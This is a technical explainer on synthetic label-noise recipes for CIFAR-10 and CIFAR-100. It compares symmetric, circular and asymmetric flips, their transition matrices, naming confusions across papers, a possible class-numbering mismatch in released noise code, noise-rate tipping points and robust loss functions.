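If the circles run inside each superclass instead, as in the experiments of Patrini and colleagues, each row of the matrix has the same numbers, and only the class that receives the flipped labels changes. Chen and colleagues tested both versions on CIFAR-100. With plain cross-entropy and 40% noise, accuracy was 44.4% inside superclasses and 45.1% around all 100 classes. Across ten training methods and three noise rates, the two versions never differed by more than two points, so in these experiments it mattered little whether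 labels flipped to a similar-looking class. The paper doesn't report the spread between runs, so smaller differences could be due to chance.

### One recipe, several names

"Pair flip" is the safest name for circular noise. Han and colleagues use it for the full circle, as do Chen and colleagues, who list it separately from symmetric and asymmetric noise. "Pairwise" is broader. Toner and Storkey apply it to any noise in which examples from each class are mislabeled as at most one other class, and each label is wrongly given to examples from at most one other class. This includes both circular noise and the usual asymmetric flips on CIFAR-10.

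Toner and Storkey put the true class in the columns, so their circular matrix has r below the diagonal. Anyone who reads the rows as the true class will reverse the direction of the flips and conclude that automobiles are relabeled as airplanes.

#### "Asymmetric" and "class-dependent"

These two names are most confusing on CIFAR-100. Luo and colleagues introduce "class-dependent asymmetric" noise as confusion between semantically similar classes. Their CIFAR-10 flips fit that description, but on CIFAR-100 they flip each class to the next in the whole list, and the last class to the first. Zhang and Sabuncu also flip each CIFAR-100 class "into the next circularly" and do not mention superclasses. They call this class-dependent noise, although their formal definition of the term covers all class-conditional noise, including symmetric noise.

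*Drainage* (2025) uses "class-dependent" to mean circular flipping within each superclass, at noise rates of up to 45%. Specialists have confused this scheme with circular flipping across all classes. Toner and Storkey, for example, list Zhang and Sabuncu's paper among those that flip within superclasses, which contradicts the paper's own description.

#### "Flip"

"Flip" noise may not be circular. *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* specifies one wrong label per class but doesn't explain how to choose it. *Generalized Data Weighting via Class-level Gradient Manipulation* states only that each class "randomly flips to another class".

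If the generator picks a random target for each class independently, several classes can flip to the same one. On CIFAR-10, three or four of the ten classes would then typically receive no wrong labels, while others would receive them from two or more classes. At 45% noise, a class that loses 45% of its own images and is the target of two others would have about 2,750 correct images and 4,500 wrong ones under its label. Within each true class, correct labels still outnumber wrong ones by 10 percentage points (55% to 45%), but the label counts are no longer balanced across classes.

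*Meta-Weight-Net* (2019) uses "flip noise" for another scheme, which splits the errors equally between two randomly selected classes. At a total noise rate of 40%, the true label has a probability of 0.6 and each of the two wrong labels 0.2. The margin between the true label and either wrong one is 40 percentage points, twice that of circular noise at the same rate. *Generalized Data Weighting via Class-level Gradient Manipulation* cites this paper as the source of its noise settings but describes only one target class.

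*MetaInfoNet* (2020) avoids the ambiguity by naming the variants "Flip-1" and "Flip-2" after the number of target classes, and describes Flip-1 as harder. At 20% Flip-1 noise, all four reweighting methods it compares were still close to their best accuracy in the last ten epochs. At 40%, where the correct label's lead over the wrong one shrinks from 60 points to 20, the accuracy of three of the four fell sharply after peaking.

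## Flips between similar classes: truck to automobile, cat and dog

Asymmetric noise moves labels only between classes that a person might plausibly confuse. Most CIFAR-10 experiments of this kind use a list that Patrini and colleagues published in 2017:

- truck → automobile
- bird → airplane
- deer → horse
- cat → dog
- dog → cat

An image from one of these five classes gets the listed wrong label with probability r and otherwise keeps its own. Airplanes, automobiles, frogs, horses and ships always keep their labels.

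Patrini and colleagues wanted to "mimic some of the structure of real mistakes for similar classes". They gave no measurements to support their choice of pairs, and no reason why three of the flips run in only one direction. Someone who calls some trucks automobiles would presumably sometimes make the opposite mistake. Their list for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, also has three one-way flips (2 → 7, 3 → 8 and 7 → 1) and one swap (5 and 6), so it too flips labels in five of the ten classes.

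### The matrix

With the class numbers that CIFAR-10 uses, a few lines of Python build the transition matrix:

```python
T = np.eye(10)
for a, b in [(9, 1), (2, 0), (4, 7), (3, 5), (5, 3)]:
    T[a, a], T[a, b] = 1 - r, r
```

Each row of the transition matrix sums to 1, but some columns don't. The columns for airplane, automobile and horse sum to 1 + r, those for bird, deer and truck sum to 1 − r, and the other four sum to 1. Multiplying a column sum by 5,000 gives the expected number of training images with that label. Under symmetric and circular noise every column sums to 1, so the expected label counts are equal.

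Patrini and colleagues released their noise generator in *noise.py*, which sets the same entries. The comment above the line that turns deer into horses wrongly reads "automobile -> truck", a flip the recipe doesn't include. Anyone reimplementing the recipe should copy the numbers and ignore that comment.

### 40% noise with 20% wrong labels

At r = 40%, about 2,000 of the 5,000 labels in each of the five affected classes are flipped. About 10,000 of the 50,000 images are therefore mislabeled, an actual noise rate of about 20%. Patrini and colleagues warn in the caption of their results table that the meaning of their noise setting depends on the kind of noise and the number of classes.

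The warning is easy to miss when a table places a "40% symmetric" column beside a "40% asymmetric" one. If the symmetric generator excludes the true class, 40% symmetric noise produces 20,000 wrong labels, while 40% asymmetric noise produces 10,000, the same number as 20% symmetric noise.

Asymmetric noise destroys less information than circular or symmetric noise with the same number of wrong labels. At a nominal rate of 40%, which makes 20% of all labels wrong, a label with asymmetric noise provides 2.77 of the 3.32 bits needed to identify the true class. With the same share of wrong labels, a label provides 2.60 bits under circular noise and 1.97 under symmetric noise. Under asymmetric noise, five of the ten labels identify the true class with certainty, and each of the others leaves two possible classes.

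Experimenters usually keep the asymmetric rate below 50%. *Introducing Fractional Classification Loss for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) tests symmetric noise up to 80% but asymmetric noise only at 20% and 40%. In *GAMR*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) went up to 49%, which makes 24.5% of all labels wrong. At that rate, an affected class keeps about 2,550 correct labels and loses about 2,450. If the generator draws each label independently, at least one of the five affected classes will by chance have most of its images mislabelled in about one run in three. Patrini and colleagues also tried 60%, which mislabels most images in all five classes by design.

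### What each label contains

The noise rate within a class tells only half the story, because a network sees labels and not true classes. The table gives the expected make-up of each label in the CIFAR-10 training set at r = 40%:

| Label | Correct | Wrong | Total | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| airplane | 5,000 | 2,000 birds | 7,000 | 71% |
| automobile | 5,000 | 2,000 trucks | 7,000 | 71% |
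| bird | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 | 100% |
| cat | 3,000 | 2,000 dogs | 5,000 | 60% |
| deer | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 | 100% |
| dog | 3,000 | 2,000 cats | 5,000 | 60% |
| frog | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 100% |
| horse | 5,000 | 2,000 deer | 7,000 | 71% |
| ship | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 100% |
| truck | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 | 100% |

When 40% of trucks are relabelled as automobiles, every image labelled "truck" is a truck, but more than a quarter of the images labelled "automobile" are also trucks, even though no automobiles were relabelled. At noise rate r, the share of correct labels is 1/(1 + r) among images labelled airplane, automobile or horse, and 1 − r among those labelled cat or dog. At r = 20%, these shares are 83% and 80%.

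The recipe also makes the labeled class sizes unequal. "Automobile" now appears 7,000 times and "truck" 3,000 times, a ratio of 2.3 to 1. The ratio is 1.5 at r = 20% and 2.9 at r = 49%. The test set still has 1,000 images of each class. A method therefore has to handle both wrong labels and a mismatch between training and test label frequencies, and a poor score doesn't show which of the two caused it.

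Anyone who knows that CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class can also infer from the 3,000 "truck" labels that 40% of the trucks were relabeled. They can't tell from the counts which class the trucks were moved to, since "airplane", "automobile" and "horse" all have the same surplus. The exchange between cats and dogs doesn't change the counts.

### One-way flips and swaps

The difference between the two kinds of flip matters most for ambiguous pictures. At r = 40%, a blurry vehicle that is a truck with probability q and otherwise an automobile is labelled "truck" with probability 0.6q and "automobile" with probability 1 − 0.6q. "Truck" is the more probable label only if q is above 83%. A network that learns these probabilities perfectly and predicts the most probable label will therefore classify a vehicle as an automobile even when it has an 80% probability of being a truck.

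Swapping cat and dog labels with 40% probability has no such bias. If a blurry animal is a cat with probability q and otherwise a dog, its label is "cat" with probability 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), or 0.4 + 0.2q. This exceeds one half exactly when q does, so an ideal network would still pick the more likely animal. The margin would be thin, since even an unmistakable cat is labeled "cat" with only 60% probability and "dog" with 40%.

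Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* that, in general, label noise is most likely to change the most probable class of images that were already ambiguous. In the one-way pairs of the CIFAR-10 recipe, the most probable class of such images therefore tends to shift from bird to airplane, truck to automobile and deer to horse.

A method can remove this bias without finding a single wrong label. Suppose it treats the training set as imbalanced and weights each label in inverse proportion to its frequency, a standard remedy for unequal classes. "Truck" labels then count 1/(1 − r) times as much as before, and "automobile" labels 1/(1 + r) times as much. For the ambiguous vehicle, the weighted evidence favours "truck" when

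q > (1 − (1 − r)q)/(1 + r),

which simplifies to q > 1/2. The boundary is back where it was with clean labels, at any r below 100%. The same weighting does nothing for cats and dogs, because those labels are equally frequent already. A method that rebalances classes may thus gain on three of the four pairs for reasons that have little to do with robustness to wrong labels, and it would gain nothing from the same step under symmetric or circular noise.

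Average test accuracy does not show these differences between classes. Per-class accuracy would show whether the remaining errors are trucks classified as automobiles, which would suggest the shifted boundary, or cats and dogs confused in both directions.

### Variants of the CIFAR-10 list

Toner and Storkey state that every paper with asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10 uses the list of label flips from Patrini and colleagues, except one by Li and colleagues (2021), which flips labels circularly. This is nearly right about common practice, but published descriptions vary more than that.

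*Towards Harnessing Feature Embedding for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (2022) gives deer and horse, and dog and cat, as examples of similar classes, with flips in both directions. Feng and colleagues give the same two swaps. In the original list, by contrast, horse images keep their labels. Both papers offer the pairs only as examples, so readers can't tell whether bird and truck labels flip too. *Drainage* lists cat → dog without the reverse, but it says that it follows earlier work, so the omission may be a misprint. Another published version of the list leaves out truck → automobile.

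If researchers implemented these descriptions literally, the same nominal 40% would mean different things:

| CIFAR-10 flips | Classes losing labels | Actual noise rate | Images per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full list of Patrini and colleagues | 5 | 20% | 3,000 to 7,000 |
| Without truck → automobile | 4 | 16% | 3,000 to 7,000 |
| Cat → dog, but not dog → cat | 4 | 16% | 3,000 to 7,000 |
| Only the swaps deer–horse and cat–dog | 4 | 16% | 5,000 each |
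| Full list plus horse → deer | 6 | 24% | 3,000 to 7,000 |

The wording may well differ more than the experiments, because researchers often reuse an existing generator and describe it loosely. But a real difference in the flips would matter when they also reuse old scores. Feng and colleagues list 85.0% for plain cross-entropy and 93.4% for DivideMix at 40% asymmetric noise, the same figures that Peng and colleagues list in *GAMR*, so both teams probably copied them from earlier work. The better of Feng and colleagues' two proposed methods scored 93.1%, but its 0.3-point gap from DivideMix means little unless both methods trained on the same flips.

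### Two versions for CIFAR-100

Choosing similar pairs by hand is impractical for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, so experimenters use its 20 superclasses. Patrini and colleagues flip each class to the next one in its superclass, and the last to the first. For the aquatic mammals, in alphabetical order, this gives beaver → dolphin → otter → seal → whale → beaver. If the classes are numbered by superclass, the transition matrix consists of twenty 5 × 5 blocks along the diagonal, each a small version of the circular matrix.

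This version changes labels in every class. At r = 40%, a class of 500 images keeps about 300, loses 200 and receives 200 from its neighbour. About 60% of the images under each of the 100 labels are therefore labelled correctly, the classes stay equal in size, and the actual noise rate equals the nominal one. A setting of "40% asymmetric" produces 20,000 wrong labels on CIFAR-100 but 10,000 on CIFAR-10. Peng and colleagues use 40% on both datasets, as does *Introducing Fractional Classification Loss for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels*. Part of the larger drop in accuracy that such papers tend to report for CIFAR-100 must come from the doubled noise rather than the harder task.

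Flipping each label to the "next" class requires a specified class order. Toner and Storkey describe an order for the aquatic mammals that goes from beaver to otter to dolphin, which is not alphabetical. Five classes can form 24 different circles. The choice doesn't affect the noise rate, but it determines whether otters are mislabeled as seals or as dolphins.

The superclasses group classes by theme, and classes that share a theme need not look alike. In the first vehicle superclass, flipping each class to the next in alphabetical order relabels bicycles as buses and trains as bicycles. Dolphins are never relabeled as sharks, despite looking similar, because sharks are in the fish superclass. So even a correct implementation produces many errors that a careful person would rarely make.

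Other researchers use a different rule under the same name. In each superclass, they pick two of the five classes at random and swap their labels with probability r. Only 40 of the 100 classes are affected, so the actual noise rate is 0.4r. A nominal rate of 40% therefore gives an actual rate of 16%, or 8,000 wrong labels, compared with 20,000 under the circular rule.

The random choice of pairs also makes experiments differ. A superclass of five classes has ten possible pairs, and some are easier to confuse than others. The generator might swap maple and oak or palm and pine among the trees, and bus and train or bicycle and pickup truck among the vehicles. Two researchers who follow the same description with different random seeds will corrupt different classes, so repeating the experiment requires the list of pairs.

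### Do blocks of five class numbers match the superclasses?

According to a comment in *noise.py*, the released code for the circular version keeps mistakes inside one superclass, "e.g. 'fish'", but this may not be true. The code builds its CIFAR-100 matrix from twenty blocks of five consecutive class numbers (0 to 4, 5 to 9 and so on), which match the superclasses only if the classes are numbered superclass by superclass. The comment also gives the size of a superclass as ten, though the code correctly uses five.

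The standard numbering is alphabetical. *Mappings between fine (classes) and coarse labels (superclasses) for CIFAR100* (adam-dziedzic, 2020) lists the classes in numerical order, beginning with apple, aquarium fish, baby, bear and beaver. These five come from different superclasses: fruit and vegetables, fish, people, large carnivores and aquatic mammals. Applied to this order, the code would relabel apples as aquarium fish, babies as bears, and beavers as apples.

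Across all twenty blocks, the result would be far from the intention. Only 6 of the 100 flips stay inside an official superclass: bee → beetle, cattle → camel, leopard → lion, porcupine → possum, telephone → television and tractor → tank. Each class flips to the next one alphabetically, as in circular flipping around all 100 classes, except that the last class in each block flips to the first class in that block. The two matrices therefore agree on 80 of the 100 flips.

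Whether the mismatch occurs depends on the data loader. Loaders generally leave the class numbers unchanged. SymJAX, a Python library, and torchvision, PyTorch's image library, both read the fine labels directly from the official file. At least one publicly shared CIFAR-100 loader applies the blocks of five to torchvision's labels without reordering them, so the mismatch is certain in that code and its "asymmetric" noise mostly mixes unrelated classes.

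It is unclear whether Patrini and colleagues' blocks are correct. Their noise generator receives the labels from a separate program, and the blocks are correct if that program renumbers the classes by superclass. They thank the developers of Keras, whose *CIFAR100 small images classification dataset* page describes a loader that returns the fine labels by default. This is a reason to check, but it doesn't prove an error. It is also unclear whether the blocks are correct in the noise module of Mammoth, a library from the computer vision group AImageLab. The module's documentation credits Patrini and colleagues and describes a matrix for "the number of classes in the superclass", but doesn't specify how the classes are numbered.

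The question also affects comparisons between recipes. For example, Chen and colleagues treat flips within superclasses and flips to a neighbouring class as separate kinds of noise. If a generator split the alphabetical labels into blocks of five, the two kinds would share 80% of their flips on CIFAR-100, and similar scores under both would be weak evidence on whether resemblance between classes matters. Chen and colleagues describe flips within superclasses and may have implemented them correctly, but only the code or the corrupted labels could confirm it.

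The safe way to build the matrix is to use the coarse labels, which come with every CIFAR-100 image:

```python
T = np.eye(100)
for s in range(20):
    m = np.unique(fine[coarse == s])
    T[m, m] = 1 - r
    T[m, np.roll(m, -1)] = r
```

Here `fine` and `coarse` are the class and superclass numbers of the training images, and `m` holds the five classes of one superclass. You can also test any existing generator by checking, among the images whose labels changed, how often the new label belongs to the image's own superclass. This should be 100%, but it would be about 6% if the generator grouped the alphabetical labels into consecutive blocks of five.

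### What the recipe tests

Asymmetric noise concentrates label errors among classes that look alike, which makes them hard to spot early in training. Suppose a half-trained network is given a picture of a truck and outputs probabilities of 0.55 for truck, 0.40 for automobile and 0.01 for frog. If symmetric noise has changed the label to "frog", the cross-entropy loss is 4.6, and a method that discards or down-weights high-loss examples will catch the error. If asymmetric noise has changed it to "automobile", the loss is only 0.9, close to the 0.6 for the correct label, because the network does not yet separate the two classes well.

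Methods that replace doubtful labels with the network's predictions face a related problem under asymmetric noise, because the network's own mistakes often match the false labels. For example, a network that confuses trucks with automobiles will tend to confirm the label "automobile" on a picture of a truck. Such matches are rare under symmetric noise. The asymmetric recipe is probably most useful for testing whether a method avoids this problem.

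The clean half of CIFAR-10 creates a different difficulty, and the gap between nominal and actual noise makes it worse. Consider a network that has learned the label probabilities exactly at r = 40%, and ignore ambiguous pictures. Its losses form three groups:

- 25,000 airplanes, automobiles, frogs, horses and ships, all correctly labelled, with a loss of 0
- 15,000 correctly labelled birds, cats, deer, dogs and trucks, with a loss of 0.51
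- 10,000 wrongly labelled images from the same five classes, with a loss of 0.92

Many methods keep only the images with the lowest losses and need to be told how many to keep. If losses are lowest in the clean classes and next lowest for correctly labelled images in the other classes, a method given the actual noise rate of 20% keeps exactly the 40,000 correctly labelled images. Given the nominal 40%, it keeps 30,000, including all 25,000 from the clean classes but only 5,000 of the 15,000 correctly labelled images in the other classes. The network would then train on about 1,000 trucks and 5,000 automobiles. Real losses scatter far more than this, so the imbalance would be less extreme, but clearly in the same direction.

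Methods that set the loss threshold automatically can also fail. Peng and colleagues fit two overlapping bell curves to the losses and treat the images under the curve with the lower mean as reliable. In the idealised example, the widest gap in the losses is between 0 and 0.51, and a split there separates the untouched classes from the corrupted ones instead of correct labels from wrong ones. In practice, these methods split the images early in training, before the network has learned the noisy probabilities, and some then select images class by class to reduce this problem.

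Comparing symmetric and asymmetric scores cannot isolate the effect of similarity. On CIFAR-10 alone, moving from symmetric to asymmetric noise also changes the number of wrong labels, gathers them in one wrong class per true class, makes the label counts unequal and leaves half the classes clean. A fairer control would keep the asymmetric recipe and change only which class each mislabeled class is flipped to. Flipping trucks to "horse", birds to "automobile" and deer to "airplane" keeps the noise rate and every label count the same but removes most of the resemblance. Any difference in accuracy between the two asymmetric versions would then come from how much the paired classes look alike.

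## How much noise each recipe allows before the true class is lost

Each recipe has a noise rate above which some wrong label is more probable than the true one. Above that rate, extra training data stops helping, because a network that learns the label probabilities perfectly will predict the wrong class. On CIFAR-10 this limit is 90% for symmetric noise that excludes the true class and 50% for circular and asymmetric noise. Those figures hold for images that clearly belong to one class. Ambiguous images lower the limit for circular and asymmetric noise, and real networks lose accuracy at noise rates well below it.

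### Class-preserving noise

Toner and Storkey call noise class-preserving if the most probable label of every possible image x is still its most probable true class:

argmaxⱼ p(ỹ = j | x) = argmaxⱼ p(y = j | x)

Here argmax means the class with the highest probability. In their example of noise that breaks the rule, wolves in a set of animal pictures get the label "dog" more often than "wolf".

The best possible classifier picks the most probable class for every image. Class-preserving noise doesn't change which class that is, so a classifier that makes the fewest possible errors on the corrupted labels also makes the fewest possible on the true ones. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, an experimenter could ignore the noise.

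Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric Loss Functions for Learning with Noisy Labels*, use a similar condition, which they call clean-labels-domination. An image must be more likely to keep its true label than to receive any particular wrong one. For class-conditional noise, the diagonal entry must be the largest in each row of the transition matrix. The two conditions agree if every image's class is certain. If some images are ambiguous, noise can satisfy clean-labels-domination without being class-preserving.

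### Limits for clear images

The label probabilities of an image that is certainly a cat are the "cat" row of the transition matrix. Comparing the diagonal entry with the largest other entry in the row gives the limit for each recipe:

- **Symmetric, true class excluded:** 1 − r > r/(K − 1), so r must be below (K − 1)/K. This is 90% on CIFAR-10 and 99% on CIFAR-100.
- **Symmetric, redrawn from all classes:** 1 − r + r/K > r/K, which holds for any r below 100%.
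- **Circular:** 1 − r > r, so r must be below 50%, however many classes there are.
- **Asymmetric:** the limit is also 50%, but on CIFAR-10 it applies only to the five classes that lose labels. At the limit, 25% of all labels are wrong.

At a nominal noise rate of 60%, an ideal network would still classify every clear CIFAR-10 image correctly under symmetric noise. Under asymmetric noise it would score 50%, because it would get only the five untouched classes right. Under circular noise it would score zero, because it would always predict the next class.

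These limits apply to a classifier that predicts the most probable label. At 60% circular noise, someone who knows the recipe can still recover the true class by moving every prediction back by one class. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) points out that correction with a known transition matrix works as long as the matrix is invertible. With ten classes, the circular matrix is non-invertible only at exactly 50% noise.

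### Why ambiguous images lower the limit

Suppose an image belongs to class k with probability pₖ. Under symmetric noise that excludes the true class, the probability that it receives label k is

(1 − Kr/(K − 1)) × pₖ + r/(K − 1).

The multiplier is positive when r is below (K − 1)/K, so the classes stay in the same order, as they do with redrawing. Ambiguity therefore does not affect the limit.

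Circular noise treats neighbouring classes unequally. Take a picture that is a cat with probability q and otherwise a deer, the next class in the CIFAR-10 order. Its label is "cat" with probability (1 − r)q and "deer" with probability rq + (1 − r)(1 − q). "Cat" stays ahead only if

r < (2q − 1)/(3q − 1).

The limit falls even faster for the one-way flips in asymmetric noise, such as truck to automobile. A picture that is a truck with probability q and otherwise an automobile is more likely to be labeled "truck" than "automobile" only if r < 1 − 1/(2q).

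| Probability of the likelier class | Symmetric, CIFAR-10 | Circular: cat or deer | Asymmetric: truck or automobile | Asymmetric: cat or dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 47% | 44% | 50% |
| 80% | 90% | 43% | 38% | 50% |
| 70% | 90% | 36% | 29% | 50% |
| 60% | 90% | 25% | 17% | 50% |

In each row, the likelier class is the first of the two in the column heading. In the opposite case, where a deer might be a cat or an automobile might be a truck, the noise favours the likelier class and causes no problem.

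Cats and dogs keep the 50% limit because they exchange labels at equal rates, but this limit holds only for confusion between the two. If a picture is a cat with probability 60% and a frog with probability 40%, "frog" becomes its most probable label once r passes 33%, because frog labels are never changed.

Priebe and colleagues quote a result from 1992 for two classes with flip rates α and β. Training on the noisy labels without any correction can multiply the lowest achievable error by

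1 + 2|α − β|/(1 − 2 max(α, β)).

If the two flip rates are equal, the factor is 1 and nothing is lost. If one class flips at 40% and the other never does, the factor is 5. For example, suppose 40% of trucks are labeled as automobiles and no automobiles are labeled as trucks. A picture with an 83% chance of being a truck then gets each label about half the time, so a classifier trained on these labels is on the verge of calling it an automobile. That answer would be wrong 83% of the time, about five times as often as the 17% for calling it a truck.

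### From noisy error to clean error

Under symmetric noise, a simple formula connects a classifier's error on the noisy labels with its error on the true ones. Let R be the error on the true labels, and let the noise exclude the true class. When the prediction is right, which happens for a share 1 − R of the images, the noisy label disagrees with it with probability r. When the prediction is wrong, the noisy label matches it by luck with probability r/(K − 1) and otherwise disagrees. Adding the two cases gives

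R_noisy = (1 − R) × r + R × (1 − r/(K − 1)) = R(1 − Kr/(K − 1)) + r.

With two classes, this is the formula that Angluin and Laird worked out in 1988.

On CIFAR-10 at 40% noise, the multiplier is 5/9. A classifier with a clean error of 10% has a noisy error of 45.6%, and one with a clean error of 20% has a noisy error of 51.1%. The gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 5.6, but the better classifier still has the lower noisy error. At 80% noise, the same two classifiers have noisy errors of 81.1% and 82.2%. At 90%, every classifier has a noisy error of 90%, and above that the better classifier has the higher noisy error.

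Toner and Storkey checked the formula on MNIST with 36% symmetric noise. They measured both accuracies of a network after every training epoch, and the points lay almost exactly on the predicted line.

They also proved that symmetric noise is the only kind that always keeps classifiers in the right order. For the main step, suppose a recipe never changes the order of the classes for any image. If an image is certainly a cat, the other nine classes tie at zero probability, so the nine wrong labels must tie too. This means the off-diagonal entries in each row of the matrix must be equal. If an image could be any class with equal probability, all ten labels must be equally probable, so every column must sum to 1. Both conditions can hold only if all the off-diagonal entries in the matrix are the same, which is symmetric noise.

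For circular noise, the derivation breaks down where the prediction is wrong, because the chance of a lucky match now depends on which wrong class the classifier chose. If R_next is the share of images it assigns to the next class and R_other the share it assigns to any other wrong class, then

R_noisy = r + (1 − 2r) × R_next + (1 − r) × R_other.

At 40% noise, wrongly predicting the next class adds only a third as much to the noisy error as any other mistake. A noisy error of 50% could therefore mean a clean error anywhere from 16.7% to 50%. Toner and Storkey use the same case to show how weak the worst-case guarantee is.

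Under asymmetric noise, the penalty for a mistake also depends on the true class. At r = 40%, each truck classified as an automobile adds 0.2 to the expected number of errors against the noisy labels, while each automobile classified as a truck adds 1. A classifier therefore makes fewer measured errors if it favours "automobile" when it is unsure between the two.

### Losses that add up to a constant

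Symmetric losses, whose values for all K labels add up to a constant C, follow a similar formula, which Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, derived for noise that excludes the true class. If L is a classifier's average loss on the true labels, its losses for the wrong labels add up to C − L on average, so

L_noisy = (1 − r) × L + r/(K − 1) × (C − L) = L(1 − Kr/(K − 1)) + rC/(K − 1).

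Below (K − 1)/K, the same classifier therefore has the lowest loss on both noisy and clean labels, as it does with redrawing. The error rate is a special case with C = K − 1, because it counts 0 for the predicted class and 1 for each of the others. The formula for R_noisy follows.

For circular and asymmetric noise, we can't replace the wrong labels' losses with C − L, because only one wrong label is possible and its loss alone isn't fixed by the loss for the true label. Ghosh and colleagues still proved robustness to class-conditional noise, but under stricter conditions. The diagonal entry must be the largest in each row, no single loss value may exceed C/(K − 1), and some classifier must reach zero loss on the clean data.

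Mean absolute error, in the form 1 minus the probability of the given label, shows how this works. For a certain truck at flip rate r, the average loss is

1 − (1 − r) × p_truck − r × p_automobile,

where the two p's are the network's outputs. This is lowest when the network puts all its probability on "truck", provided r is below 50%. If the picture is ambiguous, the loss instead drives the network to the most probable label, which may be the wrong class. The requirement of zero clean loss rules such pictures out, and Ghosh and colleagues themselves call it restrictive.

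### Asymmetric losses

Zhou and colleagues replaced the constant-sum condition with a weaker one. They call a loss asymmetric if its average is lowest when the model puts all its predicted probability on the single most probable label. These losses aren't specific to asymmetric noise, and they include symmetric losses as a special case.

When r = 40%, an image that is certainly a truck is labeled "truck" with probability 0.6 and "automobile" with probability 0.4. Expected cross-entropy is lowest when the network outputs those same probabilities, so cross-entropy is not an asymmetric loss. An asymmetric loss would be lowest when the network outputs 1 for "truck" and 0 for "automobile".

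Whether a loss qualifies can depend on the noise. Zhou and colleagues measure this with an asymmetry ratio. Suppose a network moves a little probability from one class to another. The ratio compares how much the loss falls for the class that gains with how much it rises for the class that loses, in the least favourable case. The ratio is 1 for mean absolute error and 0 for generalised cross-entropy with q below 1. A loss is asymmetric for a given noise if

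(probability of the true label / probability of its strongest rival) × asymmetry ratio ≥ 1.

One of their proposals is the exponential loss e^(−p/a), where p is the probability of the given label and a is an adjustable parameter. Its asymmetry ratio is e^(−1/a). At 80% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, the true label is 9/4 times as probable as each rival, so a must be at least 1.23. At 45% circular noise, the true label is 11/9 times as probable as its rival, so a must be at least about 5. A larger a makes the loss flatter, and in their experiments higher asymmetry ratios gave more robust training but a poorer fit.

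If the ratio is at least 1, the guarantee holds even when the exact noise rate is unknown. It assumes that the classes don't overlap and that the network can fit the clean data perfectly, so it doesn't cover ambiguous images either. It also doesn't address how hard the loss is to train. At 40% asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10, which is within the limit for clear images, the three new losses scored between 56% and 61% when used on their own, compared with 74.7% for cross-entropy. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to underfitting.

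### Accuracy at rising noise rates

Priebe and colleagues tested how much label noise ordinary convolutional networks tolerate on CIFAR-10 without any protection against it. Each network had three convolutional blocks followed by three fully connected layers, and trained for ten epochs. They used 14 symmetric noise rates from 0% to 100% and seven circular ones: 0%, 20%, 30%, 45%, 55%, 60% and 80%. Under symmetric noise, accuracy fell very slowly until the rate approached 90%. Under circular noise, the networks tolerated rates up to about 50%, but the drop can't be located more precisely because they tested no rate between 45% and 55%.

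Both results are far above the noise level at which an earlier proof guaranteed robustness for networks with early stopping, which was only 1/(4(K − 1)) for K classes, or 2.8% for ten. But the networks were trained for only ten epochs, which probably left them little time to memorise wrong labels.

*Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) varies how many wrong classes each true class can flip to, called the spread, s. If the errors divide equally among s classes, the true label remains the most common while 1 − r > r/s, where r is the noise rate. This holds until r reaches s/(s + 1), which is 50% for a single target class and 90% when all nine wrong classes of CIFAR-10 are possible.

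The first test used artificial data, points in a plane from up to ten partly overlapping classes, with 100 training points per class. A small network was trained five times at each noise rate from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten percentage points. The noise rate at which accuracy collapsed depended on how many other classes a class's wrong labels were spread over, not on the total number of classes. When they all went to one class, accuracy collapsed at 50% noise.

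On CIFAR-10 they flipped labels to the one, two or five classes whose images looked most similar on average, and trained ResNet-32 with four methods for handling noise. The test accuracies for CleanLab, which removes suspect images before training, follow the predicted limits closely:

| Wrong classes per true class | Tipping point | 20% noise | 40% noise | 60% noise | 80% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
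| 1 | 50% | 88.4% | 83.4% | 21.7% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 67% | 88.9% | 86.3% | 73.1% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 83% | 88.9% | 86.7% | 81.7% | 50.7% |

An accuracy of 4.5% is worse than guessing, which happens when a network has learned the wrong label for most classes. The accuracy of the other three methods also fell sharply between 40% and 60% noise with a single target. Mixup, for example, fell from 77.8% to 12.3%.

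Methods could still score poorly below the tipping point. With five targets, 80% noise is just inside the limit, yet the other three methods scored between 15.9% and 28.2%. With one target, symmetric cross-entropy fell from 86.2% at 20% noise to 57.4% at 40%.

### Is cross-entropy robust to symmetric noise?

In *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization*, Novello and Tonello (2025) prove that cross-entropy is robust to symmetric noise below (K − 1)/K. Many papers describe it as not robust to label noise because it isn't a symmetric loss. Novello and Tonello argue that this misreads Ghosh and colleagues, who showed that symmetry is sufficient for robustness but not that it is necessary. Priebe and colleagues used a different argument to reach much the same conclusion for networks whose estimates of the label probabilities become exact as the dataset grows.

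At 40% symmetric noise, the true class is still the most likely label. For a clear image of a cat, a network with the lowest possible cross-entropy gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 instead of 1, but it still predicts "cat".

In practice, cross-entropy loses a lot of accuracy at noise rates well below 90%. The table shows two sets of results on CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise:

| Cross-entropy results reported by | Network | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
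|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novello and Tonello | ResNet-34 | 86.3% | 82.7% | 76.2% | 59.3% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 8-layer network | 74.7% | 58.3% | 38.7% | 19.6% |

The 8-layer network reached 90.5% accuracy with clean labels. At 40%, 60% and 80% noise, its accuracy was close to the share of correct labels in the training set (60%, 40% and 20%).

The theorem and the scores are compatible because the theorem is about the average loss over unlimited data, whereas a real network trains on only 50,000 labels and can memorise the wrong ones. It may then treat a new picture much like the most similar training picture, whose label is correct with probability 1 − r. That would explain why the 8-layer network's accuracies track the share of correct labels.

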